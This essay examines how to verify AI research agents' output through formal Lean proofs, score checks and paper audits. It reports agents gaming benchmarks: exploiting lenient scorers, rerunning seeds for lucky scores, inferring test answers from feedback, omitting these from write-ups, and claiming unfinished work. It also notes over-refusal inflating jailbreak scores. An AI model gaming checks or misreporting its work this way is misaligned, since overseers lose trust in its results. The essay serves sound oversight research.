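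A correct prediction is stronger evidence for an explanation if it was unlikely to come true otherwise. Say the director initially gives the agents' explanation a 50% chance of being right. If the prediction would come true 90% of the time when the explanation is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong, a success raises that chance to about 82%. If the prediction would come true 80% of the time even when the explanation is wrong, a success raises the chance to only about 53%. So the director has to vet the prediction, preferably with help from someone who favours the rival explanation. The test also requires retraining and a wait. Its answer covers only this kind of lie, while the original aim was to understand why the model deceives users in general.

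A written finding comes closest to that aim. The agents could write a ten-page report that names the main cause, describes the five most relevant experiments, and states which result would change their conclusion. Two researchers from outside the project would read the report and the five experiments, rerun one experiment, and decide separately whether the evidence supports the stated cause better than other possible causes. If they disagree, the milestone is not met until the agents supply better evidence. This is easier to check than a milestone to "understand" something, because the researchers know what to read and which question to answer.

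But the agents chose the five experiments, and they may have left out one that points the other way. The readers could ask for a list of all three hundred and pick some more to read, which would improve the check but also move it back towards output review. The two readers may also agree and both be wrong. If the director only has to decide whether to put the model back in front of customers, the score would be enough and this checking probably isn't worth the trouble. It is worth much more if the company is deciding whether to change how it trains all its models, and then it should probably ask for the prediction too.

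## Accepting a machine-checked proof or a checkable object

If the director has asked for a theorem, the agents can hand over a formal proof, which a computer can check. Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language and leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in, but a formal proof includes every step. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that checking one means going through every step down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. That is too many steps to check by hand, so people use a program called a proof assistant. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013.

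A very small theorem in Lean looks like this:

```
theorem tiny : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The statement is between the colon and `:=`, and the proof comes after `:=`. Here the proof is `rfl`, which tells Lean to work out both sides and confirm that they are the same. Longer proofs use many shortcuts, but Lean expands them into elementary steps. A comparatively small program inside Lean, the kernel, then checks that every step follows the rules. If the agents made a mistake anywhere in the proof, the kernel should reject it. A formal proof is therefore a certificate, like the two factors that show a 300-digit number isn't prime.

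Until recently, such certificates took more work than almost anyone could put in. Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres, estimates that its 500,000-line formal proof took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

### The Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026

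On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns where the zeta function equals zero, and it implies that the prime numbers are spread out very regularly. Alpöge released the proof only in Lean, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *No. 035* of a newsletter on AI and science. The Lean version has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second without stopping.

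The checking took a day. On November 21 a joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expressed "full confidence" that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of formal mathematics.) Nobody had read the proof through. Instead, people had checked four conditions, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out eight days before the release in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

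1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles, which means that Lean can process every file without an error.
3. The code proves that exact statement.
4. The proof is valid and does not exploit a bug in Lean.

Someone who knows the mathematics has to judge whether the statement is right. In this case experts had already done so, because Mathlib contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge released anything.

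Compiling the code takes a big computer but little thought. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and he made no claims about the proof until the company lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people reported that the code compiled and that they had obtained the same export, a 61.6-gigabyte file (7.7 compressed) that lists the whole proof in elementary steps. The export matters because AI-written code could in theory interfere with the checks while it runs, whereas a checker only reads the export as data.

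The code could compile and still prove something else. For example, agents could write their own definition of `RiemannHypothesis` that means 2 + 2 = 4, and a theorem with that name would look right to anyone who read only its last line. So community members wrote a separate file that contains the statement and relies only on Mathlib. Two independent programs, Comparator and con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly the statement in this file.

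Agents could also cheat by adding the hypothesis as an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also ran most of the checks for validity on the day of the release:

| Check | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
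| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors | Finished at 16:43 UTC |
| Run every file through Lean's kernel again | All accepted | Finished at about 18:17 |
| nanoda, a separate kernel written in the language Rust | Accepted the full export | 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| con-leche, another separate checker | Accepted the full export | 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, another separate checker | All accepted, five of them only with a higher step limit | Finished at about 21:55 |

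Older versions of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, neither accepted nor rejected the proof because they did not support one type of definition in it. The newer version of con-leche supports that type.

Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, an agent from the company whose model helped find the proof. He published the files and commands, so anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the main check. Using this agent would be a serious weakness if people had to rely on its results without being able to check them. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* describes a second set of checks at the University of Waterloo, also run with Claude Code, which found no errors either.

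On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of an ordinary proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil said that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Masullo may be able to repair them, but months of expert reading had not settled whether the proof was right.

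Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems, about 76,000 lines in its compact edition. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run. The proof had shrunk by a factor of more than 200, but the text of the statements had not changed. Anyone who had read them for the long proof had almost nothing new to read for the short one, which fits the earlier estimate that the effort to check a formal proof depends on the statement.

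### Reading the statement

Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis takes up only two lines of Lean, which are easiest to follow one clause at a time.

The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, where s is a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part. The sum has a finite value only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to every other point except s = 1. The clauses mean:

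- `∀ (s : ℂ)`: what follows holds for every complex number s.
- `riemannZeta s = 0`: the zeta function equals zero at s.
- `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)`: s is not −2, −4, −6 or any other negative even number. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so n = 0 gives −2.
- `s ≠ 1`: s is not 1.
- `s.re = 1 / 2`: under all these conditions, the real part of s is ½.

The statement would be false without the clause about even numbers, because the zeta function equals zero at −2, whose real part is not ½.

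Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts the history of the clause `s ≠ 1`. The zeta function has no value at 1, but in Lean every function must have a value everywhere. Mathlib's version takes the value −0.977 at 1, a by-product of Lean's convention that 1/0 equals 0. When David Loeffler first announced a formal statement of the hypothesis, it lacked this clause, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the value at 1 had been 0, the statement without the clause would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Because the value is not 0, the versions with and without the clause are equivalent, and Lean can prove this.

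Alpöge's release also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are sums like the zeta function but with a repeating pattern of weights, such as 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …. Mathlib had no ready-made statement of this theorem, so Alpöge's own statements needed vetting. One of these is that if an L-function equals zero at s, and the real part of s is strictly between 0 and 1, then the real part is ½.

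The strict inequality "greater than 0" is right and matches the usual form of the hypothesis, but seeing this taksome number theory, because the inequality excludes genuine zeros. For example, the pattern that gives odd numbers a weight of 1 and even numbers a weight of 0 has an L-function equal to (1 − 2⁻ˢ) times the zeta function. The first factor is zero whenever s = 2πik/ln 2 for a whole number k, and all of these points have a real part of 0, so the statement would have been false if Alpöge had written "at least 0". Leaving out patterns like this one, which come from a simpler L-function, would not have fixed the problem. The pattern 1, −1, −1, 1, 0 does not come from a simpler L-function, and its L-function still equals zero at s = 0.

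The joint statement certifies only the Riemann hypothesis itself, and Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that this was still true on November 26. Sutherland's and Rubinstein's checks cover all five theorems in the release, and Rubinstein's also include an explanation of why the theorems are stated correctly.

Artificial Wasteland counts about twenty lines that a person has to read to trust the whole release. That count is fair only for someone who already trusts Mathlib, because each line uses Mathlib's definitions, which in turn use others. Mathlib has over 100,000 definitions and more than 700 contributors, and people use the same definitions in many other theorems, so a mistake in an important one would probably have caused problems by now. The long and short proofs also use different versions of Mathlib, which leaves a small gap. Sutherland found that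 the main definitions were the same but some of the definitions they depend on were different, and has not formally checked that the two versions are equivalent.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Statement fidelity is whether a formal statement matches the result people meant. Buzzard gives an example that resembles Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. This is false in Lean, where a, b and c can all be 0. The mistake would do limited harm, since nobody could prove the statement.

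A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example based on the theorem that a continuous function on a closed interval has a highest point. Formally, there is a point x such that, for every point y, the function is at least as high at x as at y. Swapping the two halves gives "for every point y there is a point x where the function is at least as high", which is true of every function because x can be y itself. The kernel would accept a one-line proof, and a director who had not read the statement would think the agents had reached the milestone.

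*AIProver* (2026), a system that writes formal proofs of research mathematics, uses a sensible procedure for catching such mistakes. It goes through the theorem in ordinary language one clause at a time and finds the part of the formal statement that expresses each object, assumption and conclusion. Then it checks the formal statement for anything that the original doesn't contain, such as an extra assumption. An AI system can do this faster than a person can, but the director then depends on that system's judgement, which is harder to check than a proof.

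Vetting a statement can also take a lot of time. Another AI system recently produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The definitions that matter run to about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Checking them at a minute a line would take an expert about 93 hours. Buzzard thinks the best evidence for the statement is that the system proved it. A proof is good evidence that the statement is true, but much weaker evidence that it isn't too easy.

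OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 shows why the presence of Lean code is a poor acceptance criterion. About 45% of the papers had such code, and OpenAI has retracted three of the others because of a sign error. But of 290 theorems with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, and Buzzard had no reason to think that the rest would fail his tests, which people hadn't run yet.

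Sometimes the written proof and the formal proof also differ. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that an AI system's translation of a proof into Lean may give no confidence in the written argument. They also argue that the Lean proof OpenAI released with its result on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow does not match the written one. Such a mismatch doesn't affect whether the milestone "this theorem is true" was met, as long as the formal statement is right, but it matters a great deal if the director wants to reuse the written argument.

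### The gap in the matrix multiplication proof

In OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, the formal statement is narrower than the paper's theorem. As Torres (2026) points out in *No. 036*, the Lean statement covers only methods that add, subtract and multiply, while the paper's theorem also allows division. Division could in principle make a faster method possible, and the Lean proof alone does not rule out a method that uses it and takes, say, about n^2.2 steps.

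An older theorem extends the Lean theorem's limit to methods that use division. Maier notes that Volker Strassen proved in 1973 that, over infinite fields, one can remove the divisions from a method without changing the exponent. (A field is a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, such as the fractions.) So if a method with division beat 9/4 over the fractions, some method without division would beat it too, which contradicts the Lean theorem. Strassen's result does not apply directly to finite fields, but every finite field is part of an infinite one, where the same operations still multiply matrices. The Lean theorem covers every field, so the same contradiction arises there.

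This closes the gap for the exponent, although the last part of the argument is in ordinary mathematics and not in Lean. It doesn't close the gap for everything in the paper, which also states that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 10,000 that is 500 million. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that OpenAI's repository lists this bound as unformalized and still gives the review status of the formal proof as "unchecked". Go Check Yourself rebuilt all 257,771 lines of the code, and two kernels accepted it with only the standard axioms. A director who needs the exponent can accept the result, but one who needs the 500 million figure would have to get someone to review that part of the paper.

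The audit also shows that additional Lean proofs can close this kind of gap. The paper's result has a consequence for ordinary circuits of yes-or-no switches that test whether all the items in a list are different, but OpenAI's code covers only a special type of network. Go Check Yourself gives a formal proof that any ordinary circuit can be converted into such a network without becoming much bigger.

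### Bugs in the checker

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs, including soundness bugs, which let it accept a proof of something false. Lean's developers published a postmortem on one in August 2026, and Lean could have others. This was a small worry when people wrote proofs by hand, because someone who honestly believes a theorem is unlikely to trigger such a bug without noticing. Agents rewarded for every accepted proof might find one and use it.

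Running several kernels is a good defence against false proofs. A false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had to get past Lean's own kernel and several checkers that different people wrote in different programming languages. These checkers all apply the same logic, so their mistakes may not be fully independent. However, con-leche and con-ron come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is consistent.

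Comparator guards against most of the other ways to cheat. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, a successful run guarantees that the code proves the statement in the director's own file, uses only the permitted axioms and passes the kernel. The guarantee has conditions, one of which is that the agents' code must not escape from the sandbox, a closed-off environment in which Comparator runs it. Lean's reference manual suggests keeping Comparator for high-risk cases such as prize competitions. A director whose agents work for a reward is in much the same position as a competition organiser, so it makes sense to use Comparator every time.

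Terence Tao and other mathematicians now help run a registry that does this routinely. Tao (2026) explains in *Palomar* that anyone who submits a proof has to provide a short "challenge file" that states the result in readable Lean, along with a proof of any length and a description in ordinary language. Comparator checks the proof against the challenge file. A language model then judges whether the description matches the challenge file, and this step can go wrong. Tao stresses that Palomar is not a peer-reviewed journal and that its checks provide much less information than a human review about whether a result is new or interesting. A director can still copy the format, since it makes the few lines a person has to read easy to find.

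### Counterexamples and constructions

Some milestones need no formal proof, because the agents can deliver an object that a short program can test. Euler conjectured that a fifth power is never the sum of fewer than five other fifth powers. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Both sides come to 61,917,364,224, so the conjecture is false.

Other objects take more computing to test. A sorting network is a fixed series of comparisons, each of which swaps two numbers if they are in the wrong order. It could be given infinitely many different lists, but a theorem guarantees that it sorts all of them if it sorts every list of zeros and ones. For a network that sorts 31 numbers, that means testing 2³¹ lists, or about 2.1 billion, which a computer can manage. The test shows that the network works, but not whether a smaller one exists or has been published.

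Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, tried this approach on fourteen problems with an AI research agent that cost about $180 in model usage. One result raised a bound on the noise a quantum channel can tolerate from 0.064956 to 0.064966, and an exact calculation confirmed it. A director would still have to judge whether an improvement of 0.00001 is worth having. In three further runs, the agent also chose the problem and wrote the program that checked the answers. All three tied the known records, including one for a sorting network with 31 inputs and 180 comparisons.

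The weak point is the checking program. Agents exploited lenient scoring programs four times in Ganesan's trials, usually at the first attempt. Ganesan therefore added safeguards for the three runs without human help. The program had to give the right answer on cases with known outcomes, a second agent tried to get bad solutions past it, and a third agent wrote its own checker without seeing the original. Before one search began, these safeguards revealed that the record the agent meant to beat was out of date. But in one run the score misdirected the search, and none of the safeguards caught it. A person should read the checking program, which is usually short, as carefully as a formal statement, because it is an acceptance criterion written in code.

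### Verified software

The same tools can prove things about software. Here the statement to be proved is a specification of what the program must or must not do. Agents trying to prove a program safe may have to fix bugs in it first, since nobody can prove a program free of an error it has.

A machine-checked proof largely meets Wentworth's concern about milestones that must hold in every possible case, because it covers every case in the specification, but it covers nothing outside it. For example, the agents might prove that a software library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size when the program using it runs in a single thread. That proof wouldn't rule out memory errors on larger inputs or with several threads running at once, and it wouldn't show that the library gives correct answers.

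Specifications can be too weak in the same way as theorems. Suppose the director asks for a sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the agents can prove it. The director also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. That is enough for sorting, but a web browser would need a vast number of requirements, and nobody knows how to write them all down. "This library has no memory errors" is a much better milestone than "this library is secure", as long as the director doesn't treat a proof of the first as a proof of the second.

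### Understanding the proof

A director can use a certificate to confirm that a theorem is true, but the certificate may not help anyone understand why. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, describes a widespread feeling among mathematicians that proofs were only ever a proxy for understanding, and proposes giving academic credit for explanations as well as proofs. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that whoever proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps needed new ideas, and that OpenAI neglected this duty.

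The day after OpenAI's release in October, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI. Volunteers have since started rewriting OpenAI's papers, and *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) invites students and enthusiasts as well as professors to help.

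If a research director's next project only uses the theorem, the certificate is enough. But if people need to adapt the method to a new problem, or judge whether it could be adapted, someone has to work through the proof. In that case the regress objection is right, and detailed review does come back, because reading the proof is itself the goal.

For the Riemann proof, the mathematicians Sahay, Sawin and Silberman have proposed a shared project, G.R.H. Polymath, to do that work. Participants would coordinate checking and simplifying the proof, write a version that people can read, sort out the related literature and study the new mathematics. Rubinstein has already written a 265-page draft guide with the help of three AI systems. It covers only the zeta function and derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen further hypotheses. It doesn't prove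 any of these outright.

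## Accepting a score on a test

Many research milestones produce a number rather than a proof. For method M, a computer can mark the trained models' answers to 2,000 questions in seconds. The engineer then only has to compare two averages, and nobody has to read the three hundred experiments.

But a score is weaker evidence than a formal proof. It shows how particular models did on particular questions in particular runs. M may have scored well by luck, it may not work on other data or on a larger model, and the questions may measure something other than what the director wanted. Anthropic and the research group Epoch AI have both had agents work towards a score, and their accounts show how much people still had to read to rule out these problems.

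### Performance gap recovered

Anthropic's project on weak supervisors, in which agents recovered 97% of a gap, dates from April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, give the details. A small model labels the training data for a larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Ideally the larger model ends up much better than its teacher. The score measures how much better:

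performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the small model's accuracy, "student" is the large model's accuracy after training on the small model's labels, and "ceiling" is the large model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student gets 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the score is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. With this teacher and ceiling, each percentage point of student accuracy adds 0.05 to the score, so if luck raises the student's accuracy by two points, the score rises by 0.1.

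The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Wen and colleagues used two small open models so that a training run took less than two hours. The two researchers spent a week tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap, a score of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the task for five days. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, and they shared findings and code. They never saw the correct answers, but they could send predictions to a server for scoring as often as they liked. The agents scored 0.97, which would mean a student with 79.4% accuracy in the example.

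The comparison was unequal because the researchers tuned existing methods and had much less time than the agents' 800 hours. That matters for judging whether agents are better researchers than people, but not for judging whether they met the milestone "recover 90% of the gap".

### Shortcuts that nobody foresaw

Wen and colleagues had put a lot of work into making the tests hard to cheat, but the agents still cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. When the researchers closed one loophole, the agents found others. On a mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it could ignore the teacher. On a programming task, the model was supposed to judge whether code was correct, but agents ran the code instead. Others worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which models were usually right. Some agents trained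 a model with many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best, or learned the answers to a few test questions from changes in their score.

The scores showed none of this. Neither did a second set of test questions from a different source, because the tricks that exploited patterns in the mathematics and programming data worked there too. Someone had to look at what the methods did. A one-sentence description is enough to disqualify a method that picks the most common answer, since it doesn't use the teacher. Lucky seeds and leaked answers are harder to spot because they concern how the agents arrived at a model, so a reader would also need the record of training runs and submissions. Anthropic's announcement of the project, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), says that the researchers detected and disqualified shortcuts like those on the mathematics and programming tasks.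 It concludes that people must inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers.

This gives the regress objection some support, but a method is much shorter than the work that led to it. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took them far less time than proposing them would have. They don't say how many hours it took, and one of them is Jan Leike, who had long argued that evaluation is easier than generation. Still, some of the methods are easy to follow. One that scored 0.68 trains the student first on the half of the examples the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them. Another, which scored 0.93, would take longer to check because it combines readings of the student's internal activity, a random search over its weights and the averaged answers of sixteen copies. Wen and colleagues expect methods to become hard to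 verify if agents optimise only for the score.

### Whether the gain carries over

The agents could submit without limit, so they had in effect practised on the questions behind the 0.97. The researchers therefore tested the two best methods for chatbot replies on mathematics and programming, tuning the settings but keeping the design. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, and the programming score was still about twice that of the human-tuned methods. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics and worsened results on programming. So the gain on the original task was probably not just luck, but a director couldn't have predicted from it how either method would do on programming.

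The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. They suspect that their way of getting the larger model's own opinion of each pair of replies was too crude, so the trial doesn't rule the method out. But it does show why a director who wants to use a method in production should include a production trial in the acceptance criterion.

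### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a larger experiment with several tests for each aim. Each aim was to reduce one of ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each behaviour, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to propose training methods, and each method got about half an hour on one chip.

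The score is similar to performance gap recovered, with a perfect result as the ceiling:

gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.8 closes 60% of the gap. The agents worked on three to five benchmarks at once, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven. For example, closing 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps gives a geometric mean of 40%, while the ordinary average is 57%.

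The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. The average over the ten was 59%. The top methods also beat the untrained models on a benchmark that the agents had never heard of, for all ten behaviours. When Chen and colleagues applied the methods they had selected to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, the gains persisted. They then ran behavioural audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke the bad behaviour and a judge model rates the worst of what happens. The trained models did better in almost every comparison. The audit is the cleanest of these tests, since the hidden benchmark had helped to choose which methods to audit. (Whether such measures track how safe a model is in use is a separate question.)

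Researchers first had to vet the benchmarks. For each one, they read about 25 questions and 25 model responses, checking among other things that the listed answers were right and that the model was misbehaving rather than just confused. With five benchmarks for each of ten behaviours, they had about 2,500 items to read, which would take about 83 hours at two minutes each. Reviewing the 1,601 methods the agents proposed would take about 2,400 hours at an hour and a half each.

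Using several benchmarks was essential. One team of agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document take over the model. Its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but 2% on a second and −12% on a third, where the model got worse. It closed 69% on a fourth, which Chen and colleagues normally withheld as the final test, so a director who relied on the fourth alone would have accepted the method.

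A score can also rise for the wrong reason. For example, a model that refuses every request never complies with a jailbreak. On one jailbreak benchmark, the methods that made models refuse too many harmless requests closed 80% of the gap, while the acceptable methods closed 29%. Chen and colleagues could tell the two groups apart only because they also measured how models responded to harmless requests.

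Their check for other side effects was weaker. All ten winning methods made the models worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, but all ten passed the check. It used only 200 test questions, so it could not reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Anthropic adds that the methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured.

### The best of a hundred tries

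Agents can try far more methods than people can, and each useless method they try is another that could pass by chance. Suppose a check wrongly accepts 1% of useless methods. If the agents submit 100 useless methods and the errors are independent, the chance that the check accepts at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 500 useless methods, the chance is more than 99%.

The size of a lucky gain also grows with the number of runs, though slowly. Suppose the scores from repeating the same training run have a standard deviation of one point. The best of 10 runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, the best of 100 about 2.5 points and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. So a method that does nothing can appear to add 2.5 points after 100 runs.

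It is usually better for the director to score the winner once more, on fresh questions and with new random seeds, than to demand a larger gain. Luck doesn't carry over, so a useless winner passes this second check only 1% of the time, even if the agents tried a hundred thousand methods to find it. To bring the overall chance of a false acceptance back to 1% over 100 tries by demanding a larger gain, the director would have to cut the chance on each try to 0.01%. This would raise the pass mark from 2.3 points above the average to 3.7, which would also reject many methods that work.

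Agents sometimes exploit luck. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. One of these reruns reached the top three for its behaviour. Luck can also raise scores when agents don't cheat. The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven behaviours for which the researchers proposed ideas. But each agent score was the best of roughly 150, which biases it upwards, and the researchers had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results.

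Agents can gain even more by learning from each score. Suppose a test has 2,000 yes-or-no questions about which the agents know nothing. The best of 100 sets of random guesses will score about 52.8%. If the agents instead reverse every answer in the sets that scored below half, then take a majority vote of all 100 sets on each question, the vote will score about 57%, though the agents would still get 50% on fresh questions.

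*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a remedy for machine-learning competitions, where entrants face the same temptation. The organiser shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and rounds the score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise the entrant sees the old best again. With a margin of five points, the random guessers would almost certainly see "50%" a hundred times and learn nothing useful. Blum and Hardt prove that under this rule the leaderboard's worst-case error grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas on ordinary leaderboards it can grow with the square root.

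But agents with a genuine gain of three points wouldn't see it either, so a director who cares about small gains needs a longer test. Limiting the number of submissions instead may not work, because Wen and colleagues found that a limit suppressed the cheating only when it was as tight as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Neither remedy stops an agent from finding a shortcut in the questions.

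### Scores and write-ups

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which the agents' write-ups were much better than their results. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They had not seen the paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours.

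On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training considerably. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar running times and excluded improvements that didn't come from the method itself, the figure fell to 15%. Epoch AI's figure for Fable 5 was 2%, which is no real improvement.

The write-ups gave a different impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they knew what this would do. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups described at length mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the models had built on.

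Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the agents' research carefully, which reduces the value of using them. This is the regress objection again, and it is right about part of the task. To decide whether a method is new, someone has to know the earlier work and compare the method with it. Checking whether the method performs as well as the human one is much easier. An engineer could train models with each method several times, for the same length of time, and compare their average scores on fresh questions. Both agents would have failed this test by a wide margin, and the engineer wouldn't have had to read either write-up.

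A good score also may not show whether a model discovered its method. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, achieved the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method. It had very probably been trained on the paper, and it didn't cite a source for the idea. A director who only wants a better training method may not mind, but Astra's score is poor evidence that a model can invent one.

### Checking the score of method M

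For method M, the engineer could proceed in five steps. The hours are again only illustrative.

1. Vet the test before the agents start (80 hours). The engineer reads a sample of questions and model answers, makes sure that both training methods get the same computing time, and tries to pass with something trivial, such as always giving the most common answer.
2. Limit what submissions reveal (5 hours). The agents practise on separate questions, and the scoring server reports only clear improvements.
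3. Score the winner once on fresh questions (20 hours). The engineer retrains the models with new seeds and runs the scoring, so nobody has to trace a number that the agents reported. If M fails and the agents try again, the next attempt needs new questions.
4. Test transfer (15 hours). The engineer tries M on another dataset and on a model closer to the ones the company will train.
5. Read the winning method and its record of submissions, but not the losing methods (10 hours). The engineer looks for anything that could raise the score without helping the model learn from less data.

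This takes 130 hours, which is 30 more than the earlier estimate for a test score but far less than a full review. If the winner turns out to depend on a shortcut, the engineer has to repeat the last three steps with the runner-up, which takes another 45 hours. The engineer would have to go through fifteen candidates before this took longer than the full review.

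## Accepting an experimental finding or a research paper

A score can show that one model lies about refunds less often than another, but not why. Suppose the director wants to know why, and sets the milestone "show whether hiding the payment records from raters causes the model to make false refund claims". The agents deliver a 20-page paper with code and data, based on three hundred experiments that nobody has read. According to the paper, the agents trained ten copies of the model. Raters could see the payment records for five of the copies, and those copies made false claims in 2% of conversations. Raters couldn't see the records for the other five, which made false claims in 8% of conversations.

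Before accepting the finding, the director needs answers to four questions. Each usually takes more skilled time than the one before:

1. Do the reported numbers come from the runs? The 2% should be the average of the five models whose raters saw the records, not the best of the five.
2. Does the code run again and give the same numbers?
3. Does the code do what the paper says? If the paper says that both groups trained on the same conversations, they should have.
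4. Does the design support the conclusion? Raters who can see the records may also spend longer on each conversation, and the extra care could be what makes the difference.

### 135 papers by AI agents

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI agents fifteen open research problems each in *Into the Unknown*, a project based at Carnegie Mellon University. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and stated in advance what each would have to show to succeed. About half the problems required a finding, such as how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its answer fails, rather than a better score. The agents could see the success conditions, the original papers, and their code and data, and they had no time limit.

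An AI judge built on GPT-6 Astra then checked the 135 papers, along with their code and logs. It found integrity defects in 114. Only one paper was complete, and none met all of the scientists' conditions for success. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agents claimed to have finished work they hadn't done. Only two papers presented typed-in results as computed ones.

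The rule was strict because a paper failed if it failed any one of about 18 integrity criteria. A judge that wrongly failed 2% of criteria at random would therefore reject about 30% of flawless papers. But the 114 papers failed an average of about four criteria each, so random mistakes at that rate can't explain most of the failures.

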